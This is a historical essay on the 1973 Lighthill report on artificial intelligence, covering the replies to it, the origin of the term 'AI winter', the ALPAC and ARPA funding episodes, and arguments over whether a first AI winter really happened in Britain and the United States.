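# The Lighthill Report and the history of the first AI winter

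## The Lighthill report and how it became the story of an AI winter

In 1973 the Science Research Council (SRC), then the main public funder of British university science, published "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey", a critical review of artificial intelligence (AI) by the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill. Most people now call it the Lighthill report. Lighthill found respectable work in automation and in computer models of the brain, but he thought that the research meant to join the two, which he identified with building robots, had largely failed. He also doubted whether AI was a single field.

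Many histories of AI give the report a larger part than that. In the standard account, researchers promised too much, Lighthill exposed them, and funding then collapsed, first in Britain and later elsewhere. The result was an "AI winter", a period when funding for AI and confidence in it fall sharply. Writers who accept that there was a first AI winter usually date it from about 1974 to 1980. Besides Lighthill, they name two American causes: the ALPAC report of 1966, in which a government committee judged machine translation a poor investment, and cuts by ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Writers still use the episode as a precedent. Bushell (2025), an archivist at the Royal Society, began his retelling for the Society, *Brain boxes*, with the current argument over whether AI is a financial bubble.

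### An outsider's survey

Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and was known for his work on fluids. He had never worked in AI, which was part of his appeal to the SRC. The Council was receiving more and more grant applications in the field, from engineers, mathematicians and biologists, and its chairman wanted an independent view. The Stanford AI researcher John McCarthy identifies the chairman as Brian Flowers in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. The Council also had to decide whether to buy a DEC-10, the expensive American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. Edinburgh, which with Sussex was one of the two main British centres, was pressing for one. The survey's independence is open to question. Bushell points to a 2020 article by the historian Jon Agar, who found that Lighthill had received a strong steer about what to conclude.

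The survey is dated July 1972, and the SRC published it early the next year. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) acknowledged that it rested on only two months of reading, conversation and correspondence. He offered it as a "highly personal view" to help other lay people, including Council members, before they turned to the specialists' reports. He thanked some fifty people by name. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, later complained that Lighthill had listed McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other leading Americans only because he had read their papers, and had never asked for their opinions. Lighthill also declined to write a summary, because he believed that a report of this kind was useful only to people who read all of it.

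### Categories A, B and C

The survey sorts AI research by its long-term purpose. Category A, advanced automation, is work that aims to replace people at specific tasks. Lighthill's examples include machine reading of print, speech recognition, machine translation, factory assembly, the packing of containers, theorem proving and the analysis of chemical structures. He judged this work as engineering, against the high standard set by conventional methods in the same years. A British automatic landing system, built on classical control theory, had satisfied the Air Registration Board that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. Lighthill thought the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and he considered machine translation the most notorious disappointment.

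But Lighthill also named successes in category A. He called Heuristic Dendral, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings, "an excellent example". AI researchers had also devised programming languages that proved invaluable to people outside the field. Lighthill thought that the programs that worked well relied on a great deal of detailed human knowledge about one problem, and that general methods had been disappointing.

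Category C covers computer studies of the central nervous system, such as models of the cerebellar cortex, the visual cortex, memory and language understanding. Lighthill treated this work as science, to be tested against what experimenters know about brains and behaviour. Most of the researchers who had entered the field ten years earlier admitted to him that they had been naively optimistic. Psychology had still benefited, because theorists who have to turn a theory into a running program quickly find out if it cannot work. The only research he advised against in this category was on programs for teaching that would compose their own material in ordinary language. He thought the 1970s were the wrong decade for it.

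If AI consisted only of automation and brain research, Lighthill argued, there would be no reason to treat it as one subject. Automation has more in common with control engineering and general computer science than with brain research, and brain research belongs with neurobiology and psychology. A funding body could handle them separately and lose very little. The case for a field called AI therefore depends on whether something worthwhile connects the two.

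Category B was supposed to link automation and brain science, and the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". By a robot Lighthill meant any device that mimics some human functions without replacing people in a useful activity, including chess programs and puzzle solvers as well as machines with cameras and arms. Researchers defended such work by what it could contribute to the other two fields. Lighthill found the results discouraging nearly everywhere. Hand-eye machines needed large amounts of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of quite different shapes. After twenty-five years of effort, the best chess programs played at the level of English county club players. General problem-solving programs had always disappointed on actual problems because of what he called the combinatorial explosion, the very fast growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger.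 He also wondered whether the men who built robots were making up for being unable to bear children, though he called the idea highly uncertain.

Terry Winograd's recent program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had persuaded some researchers that the bridge could be built after all. The program conversed in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table and moved them on request. Lighthill praised it at length, but he counted it as a contribution to the psychology of language and doubted that anyone could extend its method far beyond the table top. He still concluded that the attempt to build a bridge, his category B, was not succeeding, and that this removed the best argument for AI as an integrated field.

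How much of this verdict depends on the sorting? Quite a lot, I think one has to answer on Michie's evidence.

He observed that, in practice, category B includes any experimental programming with no obvious application to A or C. Computer chess therefore falls into B, while a robot that packs parcels falls into A. Under this definition, work leaves category B as soon as it proves useful, so whatever remains there is bound to look unproductive.

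### The replies and the debate

The SRC printed four replies alongside the survey in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). Stuart Sutherland, professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, proposed that B should stand for basic research, which aims to find the general principles of intelligent behaviour. Without it, he argued, A and C would run short of ideas and trained people. But he judged much of the British work to be about seven years behind the main American laboratories. Roger Needham, of the Computer Laboratory at Cambridge, broadly agreed with Lighthill. He thought "artificial intelligence" was a pernicious label for a mix of activities, and too indefinite for anyone to have a coherent policy for or against it.

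Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who ran a theoretical psychology unit at Edinburgh, also sided with Lighthill, arguing that AI's value to science lies in what it reveals about human thought. But he wanted more attention to the mind's "software" than Lighthill had given it, and he coined the term "cognitive science" in making this point. Michie rejected Lighthill's whole classification. He wrote that robots are laboratory equipment for testing a theory of intelligence, as wind tunnels are for aerodynamics, and he used the rest of his space to argue for the American computer.

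In June 1973 the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution on whether the general-purpose robot was a mirage. Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory.

Little of the printed exchange concerned broken promises. Lighthill did complain of "wild predictions", and quoted scientists who in 1972 still expected machines to surpass human intelligence by 2000. Sutherland answered that such forecasts had no bearing on the merit of the work, and returned to the main question dividing the four respondents, which was whether a general science of intelligence exists between engineering and psychology.

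### Where the winter came from

The phrase "AI winter" dates from the next boom. In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) met in Austin, Texas, while large companies were setting up AI groups and the Pentagon and the Japanese government were funding ambitious programmes. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel held there. Drew McDermott of Yale opened the panel by describing a worst case five years ahead, in which the government programmes fail, the start-ups go under, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He told the audience that some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", though he did not expect it to happen.

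His Yale colleague Roger Schank was gloomier, but his "dark ages" were a future in which everyone built products and nobody did science any more. An ARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on. Schank also feared a backlash in which companies with badly trained AI groups would be disappointed and their presidents would complain to people at the top of the Defense Department.

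Nobody on the panel mentioned Lighthill, and nobody described the 1970s as a winter. A member of the audience recalled severe cuts to speech research in the late 1970s. Ron Ohlander, of the Pentagon agency, replied that most of the AI programme had stayed intact. Schank remembered a colleague warning him ten years earlier, around 1974, that he was promising too much. He told this as a story about his own optimism and did not mention a collapse in funding.

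The published panel does not support later retellings of it. According to the October 2014 copy of Wikipedia's *AI winter*, Schank and Minsky, who "had survived the 'winter' of the 1970s", warned the meeting of a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders. Minsky was not on the panel. He appears in the transcript only because the journalist Mitchell Waldrop had met him at a seminar in New York State that week. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". The two may have said such things elsewhere in Austin, and a later copy of Wikipedia's *AI winter* cites a page of Daniel Crevier's 1993 book, *AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence*, for the story.

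Before Crevier, a writer could credit the Lighthill report with considerable influence without describing an AI winter. Lam (1990), a former civil servant who had sat on a government research board, wrote in *Lighthill 17 years on* that the report had cast "something of a shadow" over AI as a unitary research area in the 1970s. He thought its effect was far stronger than its literal meaning justified, especially on the great majority who had not read it. He explained that boards of well-meaning people with no view of their own are grateful to anyone who offers a firm one. Lighthill had refused to supply a summary, but others still relied on the report's reputation instead of reading it.

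In Crevier's harsher version, the report had called for a virtual halt to AI research in Britain. The roboticist Hans Moravec also told him that officials at the Pentagon agency had wanted to teach some American researchers a lesson by cutting their contracts to almost nothing. A year later, in a 1994 passage quoted in the later Wikipedia copy, a writer named Howe applied to Britain's past the term that McDermott had used for a possible future. Howe attributed to Lighthill a massive loss of confidence in AI that lasted a decade, "the so-called 'AI Winter'".

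More recent histories by AI researchers follow a similar line. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, wrote that insiders such as Michael Wooldridge and Nils Nilsson center their histories on shifts in government funding. He cites Wooldridge's account that Lighthill's attack brought down British support and led American funders to ask harder questions. Haigh denies that the first winter happened and suspects that online summaries did more than scholarly history to establish the idea.

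The two Wikipedia copies give some support to that suspicion. Both date the first winter to 1974–80. The 2014 copy ends the second winter in 1993, while the later copy, whose text runs to 2024, ends it in 2000 and notes that sources disagree about the dates. Both say that Parliament commissioned Lighthill, but it was the SRC. Both say that AI had utterly failed to achieve its "grandiose objectives", in quotation marks, but the nearest words in Lighthill's text are "more grandiose aims", which he used only of the more general kinds of robot. Both report that AI research was completely dismantled, in England or in the UK, and then list Edinburgh and Sussex, which had been the two main centres, among the places where it continued. Editors had added Haigh's objection by the later copy, under the heading "Contrary view", but they left the two winters in the introduction.

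### Did Lighthill call for a halt?

Crevier's claim does not match the published survey. Lighthill said he was offering no "detailed costed recommendations" and left decisions about projects to the SRC's ordinary boards and committees. He expected some areas within A and C to make very substantial progress over the next twenty-five years, and thought factory assembly was one of the most promising. Sutherland disliked the report but still read it as recommending support for good work on automation and on computer models of the mind.

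The exaggeration has some basis. Lighthill predicted that category B would lose prestige and then money, and a committee member could easily have taken that forecast, from someone of his standing, as advice. Acting on it would have meant cutting what Sutherland regarded as the core of AI. The published version also omits everything Lighthill had written about particular British research, so it does not show what he told the SRC in private about Edinburgh or anyone else. Crevier's sentence might be a fair summary of what Lighthill wrote about category B alone, but it is wrong as a description of what he wrote about AI in Britain.

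According to Agar, AI researchers have been so willing to repeat a story in which their own field comes off badly because it is both self-critical and flattering. In the story, researchers promised too much, too early, and suffered for it. But this also implies that the field had something great to promise, and calling the setback a winter implies that it was temporary. Lighthill's actual objection offers no such comfort, because he doubted that AI was a single field.

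## Whether the report caused the decline in Britain

The report may have played any of several roles in the British decline. Lighthill may have started the decline by turning the SRC against a field it had meant to support. He may have sped it up, or given officials a respectable reason for cuts they already wanted to make. Or he may only have written down what the SRC and its advisers already thought, in which case the SRC would have cut the funding anyway.

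### What happened after 1973

After the report, the SRC funded automation and brain research separately. Category B, the robots and general-purpose programs that were supposed to connect the two, lost its sponsor. The best-known project to end was Freddy, an Edinburgh robot that could assemble objects from a heap of parts. *End of a shotgun divorce* (Michie, 1990), a reply to Lam's retrospective, dated the project's end to February 1973. Michie described a "mass exodus" of young researchers who left Britain reluctantly because they could find no money to stay. He thought the most gifted were the most likely to go, because they could most easily find work elsewhere.

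American researchers tried and failed to change the Council's mind. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, cites a May 1973 letter to the SRC's chairman, Brian Flowers, from Nils Nilsson and ten others at Stanford, MIT, the University of Southern California and the Californian research institute SRI. Charles Rosen of SRI wrote separately in June. By December even people defending the research were arguing in Lighthill's terms, as when another correspondent offered the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's planned Mars "crawler" as a practical example of category B work.

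The size of the fall is undocumented. Michie, Lam, Bushell and Jim Howe, who led Edinburgh's AI department from 1977 to 1996, all describe lost money or lost confidence. Bushell calls the report's impact "seismic", while Howe, who wrote the passage on the "so-called 'AI Winter'" that Wikipedia quotes, uses milder words. But none of the four gives the SRC's yearly spending on AI, or counts the posts that disappeared or the people who left. Michie counted nearly 80 papers, books and theses from his own department between 1968 and 1973, but gave no figure for the years after. In *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), Howe puts the department's academic staff at four when money returned in the 1980s, but does not say how many there had been in 1973.

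The testimony about confidence is also weaker than it appears. Howe's sentence about a massive loss of confidence reappears almost unchanged in the introduction to an archived web copy, *Lighthill 1973 Report*, so the two are hardly independent sources. The introduction adds that AI research continued, and that nobody attempted another major programme until a review meeting in September 1982.

Some of the research that continued in Britain during the supposed AI winter was very good. In 1974 a committee of Edinburgh University's governing court, under Norman Feather, recommended keeping AI but reorganising it. The university created a single Department of Artificial Intelligence and moved Michie into a separate research unit. The new department was small, but it began to teach undergraduates and produced some of its most influential work in this period. David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog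 there, a programming language that strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation computing project.

### A decision already forming

Flowers had doubts before Lighthill began. On 20 September 1971 he wrote to Lighthill of "plausible charlatans", which suggests that the inquiry was not neutral from the start. A small group that he planned to chair the following year included Lighthill, Needham and Sutherland, but nobody from Edinburgh.

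The SRC had reasons to worry about Edinburgh. Michie wanted to find design principles for intelligent robots, while Richard Gregory and Longuet-Higgins wanted to use computers to understand the mind. According to Howe, they disagreed about the aims of the research from the start. Gregory, who had been handling much of the department's routine administration, left for Bristol in 1970. Bushell describes growing friction over who should take on that work and over access to computers. The university turned the department into a School of Artificial Intelligence under a steering committee, but the quarrel continued.

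According to Howe, the SRC learned of this discord and responded by inviting Lighthill to review the field. The report would then be partly a result of Edinburgh's troubles, though many histories treat it as their cause. The report also affected Edinburgh. Bushell thinks Longuet-Higgins's published support for Lighthill probably hastened his own move to Sussex in 1974.

Not everyone at the SRC shared Flowers's suspicions. In June 1972 the Council's Computing Science Committee issued a policy review that listed machine intelligence as one of three long-range subjects deserving more support. Michie based much of his argument on this review. He said that the Council had endorsed it, that Flowers had commissioned Lighthill on a personal basis after reading a draft of it, and that nobody referred Lighthill's text to the Council. In Michie's account, British policy was moving towards AI until Flowers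 and Lighthill stopped it.

This is the best evidence that the report started the decline, but it has weaknesses. Michie wrote that the Council had already published its review when Flowers turned to Lighthill, but Flowers's letter predates the review by nine months. He was seeking another opinion while the committee was still at work. The committee's panel on long-range research also had reservations about Edinburgh. It complained that the postgraduate course there gave too much space to conventional mathematics and logic and missed the subject as Americans understood it. The panel seems to have wanted more AI in Britain, but not necessarily more money for Michie. A recommendation for support also did not guarantee a grant.

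Michie dated the report's publication to April 1973, two months after the Freddy project lost its funding. The published version and the televised debate therefore came too late to influence that decision. Lighthill's text could have contributed to it before publication, however, because it had been circulating privately in government departments and agencies since the previous year.

### Why Lighthill wrote as he did

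Agar explains the report mainly by Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Agar traces this belief through Lighthill's speeches as director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment and his later campaigns for applied mathematics. In 1966, as a member of a panel reviewing Culham, Britain's fusion laboratory, Lighthill wrote a minority report with Frank Jones, an electronics executive, opposing its fusion research. That episode is valuable evidence because it involved neither AI nor Edinburgh, yet Lighthill was already prepared to oppose an ambitious programme whose practical use seemed remote.

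Michie's interest in practical work is a problem for Agar's explanation. He liked large projects that could lead to industrial applications, and in 1969 he and Howe had founded a company to sell POP-2, the programming language designed in their department. A reviewer who cared about practical links might have counted this in his favour. Agar notices the problem and asks whether Lighthill did not know about the commercial work or chose to set it aside. Michie recalled that when Lighthill visited Edinburgh, he asked to see Freddy but did not want anyone to operate it or the project's leaders to explain it. If Michie's account is right, Lighthill may not have learned much about Freddy's uses.

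The sociologist James Fleck had offered another explanation in *Development and Establishment in Artificial Intelligence* (1982). He saw the report as defending established disciplines and their prestige against a newcomer. Fleck described resentment at Edinburgh among departments with heavy teaching loads towards a well-publicised AI group that did mostly research. Lighthill also wanted to divide AI's useful parts among the older disciplines, which suited them.

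Fleck's account explains well why the report found willing readers. It explains less well why Lighthill wrote it, since he was an expert on fluids with no obvious interests of his own to defend. Other people's resentment may have influenced him. In February 1972 he wrote to Alan Cook, a professor at Edinburgh who was about to move to Cambridge, and Agar suggests that Cook's briefing could have been particularly frank. But Agar is guessing at what Cook said, and the argument from prestige needs firmer evidence.

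Thomas Haigh goes further than either of them, writing that the SRC commissioned the report "with the specific intent" of justifying the withdrawal of Michie's funding. He cites Agar's article in the same paragraph. Flowers's letter gives this some support, and so does a 1982 letter in which Lighthill wrote, with evident satisfaction, that the atmosphere created by his report had let the university reorganise AI "while Michie moved to the sidelines".

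Still, welcoming an outcome ten years later doesn't prove an intention to produce it. Agar concludes only that the SRC gave Lighthill a preliminary steer towards scepticism about AI. That is different from an instruction to close one laboratory, and Haigh produces no document containing such an instruction. Even the division into A, B and C, which did Michie so much harm, may have come from Michie himself. In a report for the SRC published in 1965, he had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge marked with a question mark between them. Agar thinks Lighthill must have based his division on this drawing, directly or indirectly.

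Agar's explanation is the best supported of these, and it may also account for what Haigh suspects. If Flowers knew what kind of science Lighthill approved of, he would not have needed to tell Lighthill what to conclude. This is speculation, but it is consistent with the letters and does not assume a conspiracy.

### The revival as a test

British funders did not reject the report before they spent heavily on AI again, which suggests that it was not the only thing holding the field back. In October 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI research for the Council, by then the Science and Engineering Research Council. They judged that Lighthill's report had been "right for its day" and recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. John Kingman, the Council's chairman, wrote to Lighthill that month, and Lighthill replied approvingly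 in November.

This is limited evidence that the report was not to blame, because Needham had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973 and Lighthill had thanked Swinnerton-Dyer in the survey. Lighthill was not a disinterested judge either. He told Kingman that his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, and complained about people who wanted AI to meddle in brain science, which was doing well, while struggling British industry lost out. The review does show that advisers could defend Lighthill's report while asking for more AI.

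The money came through the Alvey programme, a £350 million government programme in advanced information technology that began in 1983. The official reviewer of Alvey's work on knowledge-based systems estimated that it had added 150 or 200 professional staff to academic AI in Britain, and the Edinburgh department's academic staff grew from 4 to 15. Howe attributes the change of mood to successful applications, above all expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow problem. Lam gives most of the credit to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Neither suggests that anyone had first refuted Lighthill, but his report was no longer much of an obstacle once there were products to sell and a foreign competitor.

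Michie disagreed. He pointed out that Alvey's officials avoided the words "artificial intelligence" and spoke of "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", which he took as proof that Lighthill's categories still governed what they could support. He thought machine learning did not fit under the new name and had to rely on individual and commercial initiatives. He was probably right about the name, but the restriction was looser than he implied. Howe's list of Edinburgh's work in the Alvey years includes robotics, machine vision and continuous speech recognition. But much of this work had a practical purpose, and Lighthill could have put it in category A without changing his mind about category B.

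The claim that the report started the decline rests mostly on the 1972 policy review. Flowers's earlier doubts and a years-long quarrel at Edinburgh count against it. But Lighthill did more than record a settled view, since the Council's own committee wanted to expand machine intelligence, and one Council member, Eric Eastwood of the General Electric Company, disagreed with the report. Lighthill believed he had changed things. In a 1986 interview that Michie quotes, he described his role as "damping down the enthusiasm" for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists.

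The remaining claim is that Lighthill sped up the decline and made it respectable. Lam, who had experience of government committees, thought that without the report officials would have kept wavering and made somewhat random decisions about AI. Some projects, perhaps including Freddy, would presumably have survived, but it is impossible to say how many or for how long without a record of the grants.

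## Whether AI declined elsewhere: ALPAC, ARPA and the size of the field

Most AI funding in the 1960s and 1970s was American, so a winter across the whole field would have to include the United States. The dates alone rule out part of the standard account, which blames the American decline on ALPAC and ARPA, and sometimes on Lighthill as well.

### ALPAC and machine translation

By 1963 the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Central Intelligence Agency had been paying for research on machine translation for about a decade. They wanted independent advice, and in April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to provide it. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. The other members who stayed until the work was finished were the psychologist John Carroll, the linguist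 Eric Hamp, the AI researcher Alan Perlis, and two former machine translation researchers, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, a retrospective on the committee's report, notes that both had already become disillusioned with the field.

In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC accepted two reasons for an agency to fund machine translation research. The work could be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or it could promise to cut costs or meet an operational need soon. The committee judged machine translation on practical grounds alone, because the agencies had mostly funded it on those grounds. Lighthill later judged automation in much the same way.

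By that standard the machines had strong competition. Government agencies in Washington had no unfilled posts for translators, and one federal service had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 in an average month. Hutchins summarises the committee's comparison of people and machines:

- **Cost.** Agencies paid human translators between $9 and $66 per thousand words. ALPAC also counted the reader's time, and assumed from Carroll's tests that people needed twice as long to read unedited machine output. On that assumption, human translation was cheaper for any document with more than twenty readers.
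- **Speed.** The fastest human service took 15 days to translate 50 pages. Documents that went through the Air Force's machine system took 109 days, mainly because people had to correct the output and prepare it for publication.
- **Quality.** Carroll's tests persuaded the committee that readers could decipher most unedited output, but that it was slow to read and sometimes wrong.

ALPAC concluded that useful machine translation did not exist and was not in sight. It recommended spending on better ways to evaluate translations, faster human translation, and glossaries and other aids for translators. But it did not want to end research on language and computers. Pierce proposed that the NSF spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, at four or five centres. The Academy's science policy committee had asked him for this statement because it feared that agencies reading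 the report on its own would stop funding that research too.

Hutchins thinks the ALPAC report ended substantial American government funding for machine translation for about twenty years, but he warns against exaggerating its effect. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had already ended in 1962, Georgetown had received no funding after 1963, and Harvard's project had ended in 1964. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. ALPAC's figure of $20 million for government spending is also probably too high, because it included the committee's own costs, linguistic research not directly related to translation, and military grants that seem to have gone largely into computer equipment. Hutchins estimates $12 million to $13 million.

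Hutchins's criticism of the committee's methods is more serious. ALPAC printed recent output from four systems beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration, and remarked that the older sentences were more readable. But the 1954 system was designed for exactly those sentences, while the newer systems, two of them still prototypes, had to translate ordinary scientific text without preparation. ALPAC also tested whether correcting machine output was easier than translating from scratch. Eight translators found it harder, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, yet the main text quoted one unhappy translator at length. The committee also considered only the American government's need for translations from Russian, which left out international business. Hutchins still agrees that the translations were poor and did not justify the money.

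Lighthill had no part in this, though he later used ALPAC's conclusion as evidence against machine translation. ALPAC also does not explain a general decline in AI eight years later. In 1971 ARPA started a large programme on understanding speech, against the advice of an Academy committee chaired by John Pierce, who had also chaired ALPAC. ALPAC had badly damaged machine translation research, but ARPA, the main American funder of AI, was still willing to pay for work on language.

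### ARPA's money and the Mansfield Amendment

ARPA began to fund AI on a large scale in 1962, when it set up its Information Processing Techniques Office. Most of the money went to MIT, Stanford and the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon), and SRI joined them in the mid-1960s. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), MIT's Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Haigh writes in *Communications of the ACM* that ARPA held no formal competitions and did not require laboratories to promise particular results.

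This arrangement started to change in 1969. Lawrence Roberts took over the office and gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line, which researchers then had to justify to the Pentagon and Congress. That year Congress also passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. Opponents of the Vietnam War had been objecting to the military's influence over universities.

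The amendment became law on 19 November 1969 as part of Public Law 91-121, the defence authorisation act. Lighthill finished his survey more than two years later, in July 1972. Haigh misdates the amendment to 1973, the year Lighthill's report was published.

At first, the amendment mostly affected paperwork. Roberts later said that he had to describe projects differently and shift the balance towards development, but did not think he had dropped any because of it. The National Research Council likewise found that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not fall much, although ARPA asked for more interim reports and more tangible results.

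The Council's tables of federal AI spending begin only in 1984. For the 1970s there are figures that the agency gave to congressional committees. They cover the four programmes closest to AI, in millions of dollars by fiscal year:

| Programme | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 (estimate) | 1975 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent systems | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Speech understanding | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
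| Automatic programming | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Picture processing | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Total | 14.3 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 14.3 |

The total fell by about a tenth and was then due to recover. High inflation made the cut deeper in real terms, but it was hardly a collapse. The intelligent systems programme lost more, about 40% in two years. At least half of that loss came in fiscal 1973, which ended in June, only about two months after the SRC published Lighthill's report. The last two columns are estimates, so later cuts could be missing from them. The agency had regrouped its programmes by 1977, so the $8.0 million it was then reporting for intelligent systems in fiscal 1976 cannot safely be compared with the earlier figures.

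### The speech programme and the cuts of the mid-1970s

Writers who describe a sudden American collapse usually date it to 1974 and often mention the Speech Understanding Research programme. Roberts had committed $3 million a year to it for five years from 1971, and intended to follow it with a second five-year project. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon, persuaded him to aim for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people.

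Five years later, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems and Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated one. SRI and the System Development Corporation had built a fourth, but it was never tested. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance, and some of the agency's managers thought the programme had failed. The agency, by then called DARPA, did not fund the second phase. J.C.R. Licklider, the computing office's first head, who had returned to run it in 1974, later said that the project had met its main objectives but had not produced a conspicuously good device to show people.

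So the programme seems to have run for roughly its planned term, and the researchers lost a renewal they had expected. A date of 1974 for the cancellation is too early, because the agency still planned to spend $3.5 million on speech in fiscal 1975.

The pressure grew when George Heilmeier became director of the agency in 1975. He had run research at the electronics company RCA and wanted to know what the military was getting for its money. In April 1975 Licklider warned the heads of the main laboratories that Heilmeier wanted most of the AI research redirected towards real defence problems, such as reading Morse code through noise and interpreting sonar. The overall budget for intelligent systems was not to fall for the time being, but it now had to pay for applied work as well. Licklider also explained that a new director might be impatient because ARPA had spent more than $50 million on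 basic AI research in over ten years, and defence officials could not name much that the research had done for them.

Some laboratories suffered badly. SRI was heavily committed to robotics when DARPA moved money away from the field. DARPA also ended an SRI project, led for a time by Nils Nilsson, to build a computer adviser for people repairing equipment. Other sponsors replaced some of the lost funding. In *AI Summer Study* (1975), a message to the computer scientist Saul Amarel, Les Earnest of Stanford's AI laboratory wrote that the NSF was now funding work on robot arms and vision for industry. Eleven members of the Stanford laboratory's staff had published doctoral dissertations in the previous year, and another 32 graduate students were receiving direct support.

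Earnest was answering questions for a review of AI by the Jasons, a group of scientists who advised the Pentagon. He guessed that they were about as well qualified to judge AI as he and his colleagues were to judge particle physics. He was reluctant to survey how much AI research there was, because critics could use the result as "a club to bash us with". Such reluctance may be one reason the field's finances in the 1970s are still hard to reconstruct.

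### Did ARPA act on Lighthill?

The best case that Lighthill's report affected American funding is in the National Research Council's history. It says the report raised questions about that funding and led the Defense Department to set up a panel on ARPA's AI programme. Some of the panel's members were leading AI researchers. They raised some of the same questions as Lighthill, and their work informed Heilmeier, then a senior Pentagon research official. The Council concludes that the British report and the American review together moved money from robotics towards research with a defined military mission.

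This is plausible, since American researchers knew of the report (several wrote to the SRC to protest) and robotics was the part of AI that Lighthill had criticised most. But the Council relies on Fleck for the effect on ARPA's spending, and it acknowledges that its case study made little use of the funding agencies' records. It quotes no letter, memorandum or testimony in which an ARPA official used Lighthill's argument. It also records Amarel saying of the report that "it didn't affect this country".

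Amarel had helped with the 1975 review and was in a good position to know, although an AI researcher might not have wanted to credit Lighthill. Licklider's long warning to the laboratories is harder to discount. He was trying to tell friends exactly why their funding was in danger, and he discussed Heilmeier, Congress, the armed services and the lack of visible results but did not mention Lighthill.

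No one has found direct evidence that ARPA officials used the report to decide what to cut. It may have helped prompt a review, or given a sceptical official more arguments. The demand for military relevance was older than the report, and Heilmeier had his own reasons for enforcing it.

### The argument that there was no first AI winter

Haigh also makes a broader objection to the standard account, arguing that the AI community kept growing even if a few laboratories had trouble with ARPA. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the special interest group on AI of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership therefore grew by about 19% a year in the four years before the report and about 23% a year in the five years after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between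 1969 and 1978, or under 5% a year, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

Because the 1969 figure is approximate, the difference between 19% and 23% is too small to support a firm conclusion. The numbers do rule out a shrinking membership, which a general collapse of interest in AI after 1973 should have caused.

Haigh also used Google's Ngram viewer, which counts how often words appear in a large collection of books. Use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, recovered by 1970 and then grew steadily until 1980. "Cybernetics" and "automata" declined sharply in the 1970s. Citing Pamela McCorduck's early history of AI, he notes that nearly 1,000 people registered for the 1977 international conference, compared with the ten pioneers at the field's founding meeting in 1956.

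None of these figures measures funding. A student or a programmer could join SIGART without receiving a grant, and books that attacked AI also used its name. In the Ngram data, use of the phrase stopped growing in the mid-1960s, when ARPA was at its most generous, so its frequency is a poor guide to funding. The conference figure shows that the field was large in 1977, but without a figure for 1973 it cannot show whether the field had grown or shrunk since then.

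Some of the growth may also have had little to do with AI. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, according to Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. That is growth of about 20% a year, close to SIGART's rate. SIGART grew faster than the ACM as a whole, but it may only have kept pace with the number of new computer scientists. Still, a discredited field would probably not have kept pace. Haigh counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, and in 1978 the ACM recommended an elective course on AI for undergraduates.

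Haigh argues that so many people remember a winter because ARPA's cuts hurt most at the few famous laboratories whose researchers and graduates gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. These people may have mistaken their own laboratories' troubles for those of the whole field. Meanwhile, AI was becoming an ordinary academic subject at universities that had never received a large ARPA contract.

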